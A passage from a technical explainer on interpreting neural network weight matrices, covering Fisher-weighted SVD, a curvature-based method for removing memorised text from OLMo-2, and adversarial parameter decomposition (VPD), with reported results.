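Here $h_i$ is the layer's input on training example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. The formula follows from the fact that, at convergence, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ equals $-\lambda W$; multiplying by $W^\top$ gives the result. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers trained on small images, the formula generally matched the weights better than the gradient outer product did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which the original claim is almost completely wrong.

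Their formula relates singular values to the loss. To first order, deleting the term $\sigma u v^\top$ from a fully converged matrix raises the average training loss by $\lambda\sigma^2$, so ranking terms by singular value also ranks them by their predicted effect on the loss. But this approximation is only good for small changes, and deleting a whole direction can be a large one. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $\sigma = 10$, the predicted rise is only 0.01, so the curvature of the loss can easily matter more. Large language models also usually stop training long before they converge, which may be why the effects of deleting directions from their MLP matrices did not follow the order of the singular values.

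Computing the gradient outer product takes one backward pass per example and output. When computed at the network's input, it depends only on the function, not on how the network represents it. This avoids the problem of rescaled units, but *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that networks with quite different hidden units can have the same matrix. The matrix therefore cannot identify which hidden units drive the network's decisions. These tests of the ansatz compared the matrix with the weights and did not ablate its leading directions.

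### Weighting the errors of an SVD

The Fisher information of a weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to that weight. It estimates how sharply the predictions change when the weight does. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues used it to correct the mismatch between the error that an SVD minimises and the error that matters. For a matrix whose rows correspond to outputs, Fisher-weighted SVD adds up the Fisher information in each row to get a number $F_i$, then minimises

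$$\sum_i F_i \sum_j (W_{ij} - \hat W_{ij})^2.$$

This can be solved exactly by multiplying each row by $\sqrt{F_i}$, truncating the SVD, and dividing the rows by $\sqrt{F_i}$. In the earlier example of $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, if the probability of answering "yes" depends only on the second output, $F_1$ is zero and the best rank-one approximation keeps the 1 instead of the 10.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method by compressing language models. The approximations were no closer to the original matrices than those from an ordinary SVD, but the compressed models' accuracy was much closer to that of the original models. Unlike an ordinary SVD, the method needs backward passes on task data. It treats all the weights in a row as equally important, because giving each weight its own importance would rule out the exact solution, and it ignores interactions between weights.

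### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use an approximation that keeps some of those interactions. For each weight matrix, they compute the second-moment matrix $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ of the incoming activations, with eigenvectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\mu_j$. They do the same for the gradients of the loss at the layer's output, with eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The matrix then splits exactly into

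$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

The method, called K-FAC, estimates the curvature of the loss along $u_i v_j^\top$ as $\lambda_i\mu_j$, the product of how large the incoming activations are along a direction and how strongly the output responds. It assumes that activations and gradients are independent and that the loss is close to quadratic.

Merullo and colleagues keep the terms with the highest $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and delete the rest. They expected this to remove memorised text, because the loss on each memorised passage curves sharply in a different direction. These directions look flat when the loss is averaged over the dataset, while directions that many inputs share remain curved.

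They tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, by editing two MLP matrices in each of three layers. The table shows how often the model reproduced memorised passages word for word.

| | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Supervised unlearning | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Low-curvature terms deleted | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
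| Small singular values deleted | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The ordinary SVD did almost as well as the curvature method, so these results are weak evidence that including the gradients improved the ranking. The curvature method's advantage was clearer in two other models. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. The researchers also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. Both edits cut the share of these images that received the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit restored the true label more often (66.5% against 58.9%). Both edits involved some supervision, since the researchers used memorised examples to choose the layers.

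The edit affected some abilities more than others. OLMo-2 7B kept 95 to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It still recalled most common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

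A direction can therefore be important and still have low curvature if few inputs use it, as with the rare component that decided only one answer in 10,000. The ranking also leaves out the size of the term. In the quadratic approximation, deleting a term raises the loss by $\frac12 C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$, so a term with high curvature can be harmless to delete if $C_{ij}$ is small. In *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Haink (2023) likewise relates a direction's significance to both its curvature and its alignment with the weights.

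The method takes a moderate amount of computation. Merullo and colleagues collected their statistics from about 20 million tokens. It does not need correct answers, because it uses answers sampled from the model's own predictions.

### Searching for parts by ablation

All of these methods still rely on eigenvectors or singular vectors, and nearly all of them on derivatives or linear maps. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), half of them at the company Goodfire, instead train a decomposition to survive ablation. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

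$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. The terms, called subcomponents, do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of the matrix. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, such a decomposition can give each feature its own term, while an SVD has room for only two.

A second network looks at the activations and assigns each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. If $g_c = 0$, one should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The training procedure tests this by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. The total loss is

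$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

- **Adversarial and random ablation.** Both terms measure the KL divergence between the original output and the output with masks. The random masks come from a uniform distribution. For the adversarial ones, an optimiser searches for the permitted masks that do the most damage.
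- **Importance.** This term adds up $g_c^p$, where $p$ is a positive constant, so that few subcomponents count as necessary on any token.
- **Frequency.** An extra penalty applies to subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Without it, one subcomponent can combine two unrelated computations, often one for positive and one for negative inputs, much as the fire-and-ice direction in GPT-2 may have done.
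- **Remainder.** The last term keeps $\Delta$ small.

Testing many combinations of masks matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one subcomponent adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. VPD also removes them one at a time, so it has to mark both as important. However, it does not solve the problem of backups. When two parts can replace each other, VPD tends to mark only one as important, as do the learned masks over singular directions in GPT-2.

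Two earlier methods led to VPD. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used parts that were each as large as the whole model, which made it very demanding computationally. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the rank-one terms but tested them only with random ablations.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on but without the remainder, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents marked as important on each token. The increase to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training.

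The adversarial test was much harder to pass. The table shows the KL divergence from the original output as the optimiser took more steps to find harmful masks.

| Optimisation steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67, so a long enough search can destroy most of the model's behaviour by removing only subcomponents that VPD rates as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable. Still, the importance scores are reliable only against random or fairly weak attacks.

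The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace each MLP layer with a sparse substitute. VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective, but it no longer had a consistent lead when the objectives matched. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, VPD still used about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the parts available at either size tested, often by splitting one part into several narrower ones. This suggests that VPD's parts depend more on the network than on how many parts are available.

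VPD requires a full training run, with repeated passes through the model and an inner search for harmful masks, while the other methods need one set of statistics and an eigendecomposition. Its results also depend on the training text, because it never tests whether a subcomponent matters on inputs outside that text. However, VPD gives every subcomponent a separate importance for each token, so it can show that a subcomponent matters on one input and not on the next, which a single rank cannot show.
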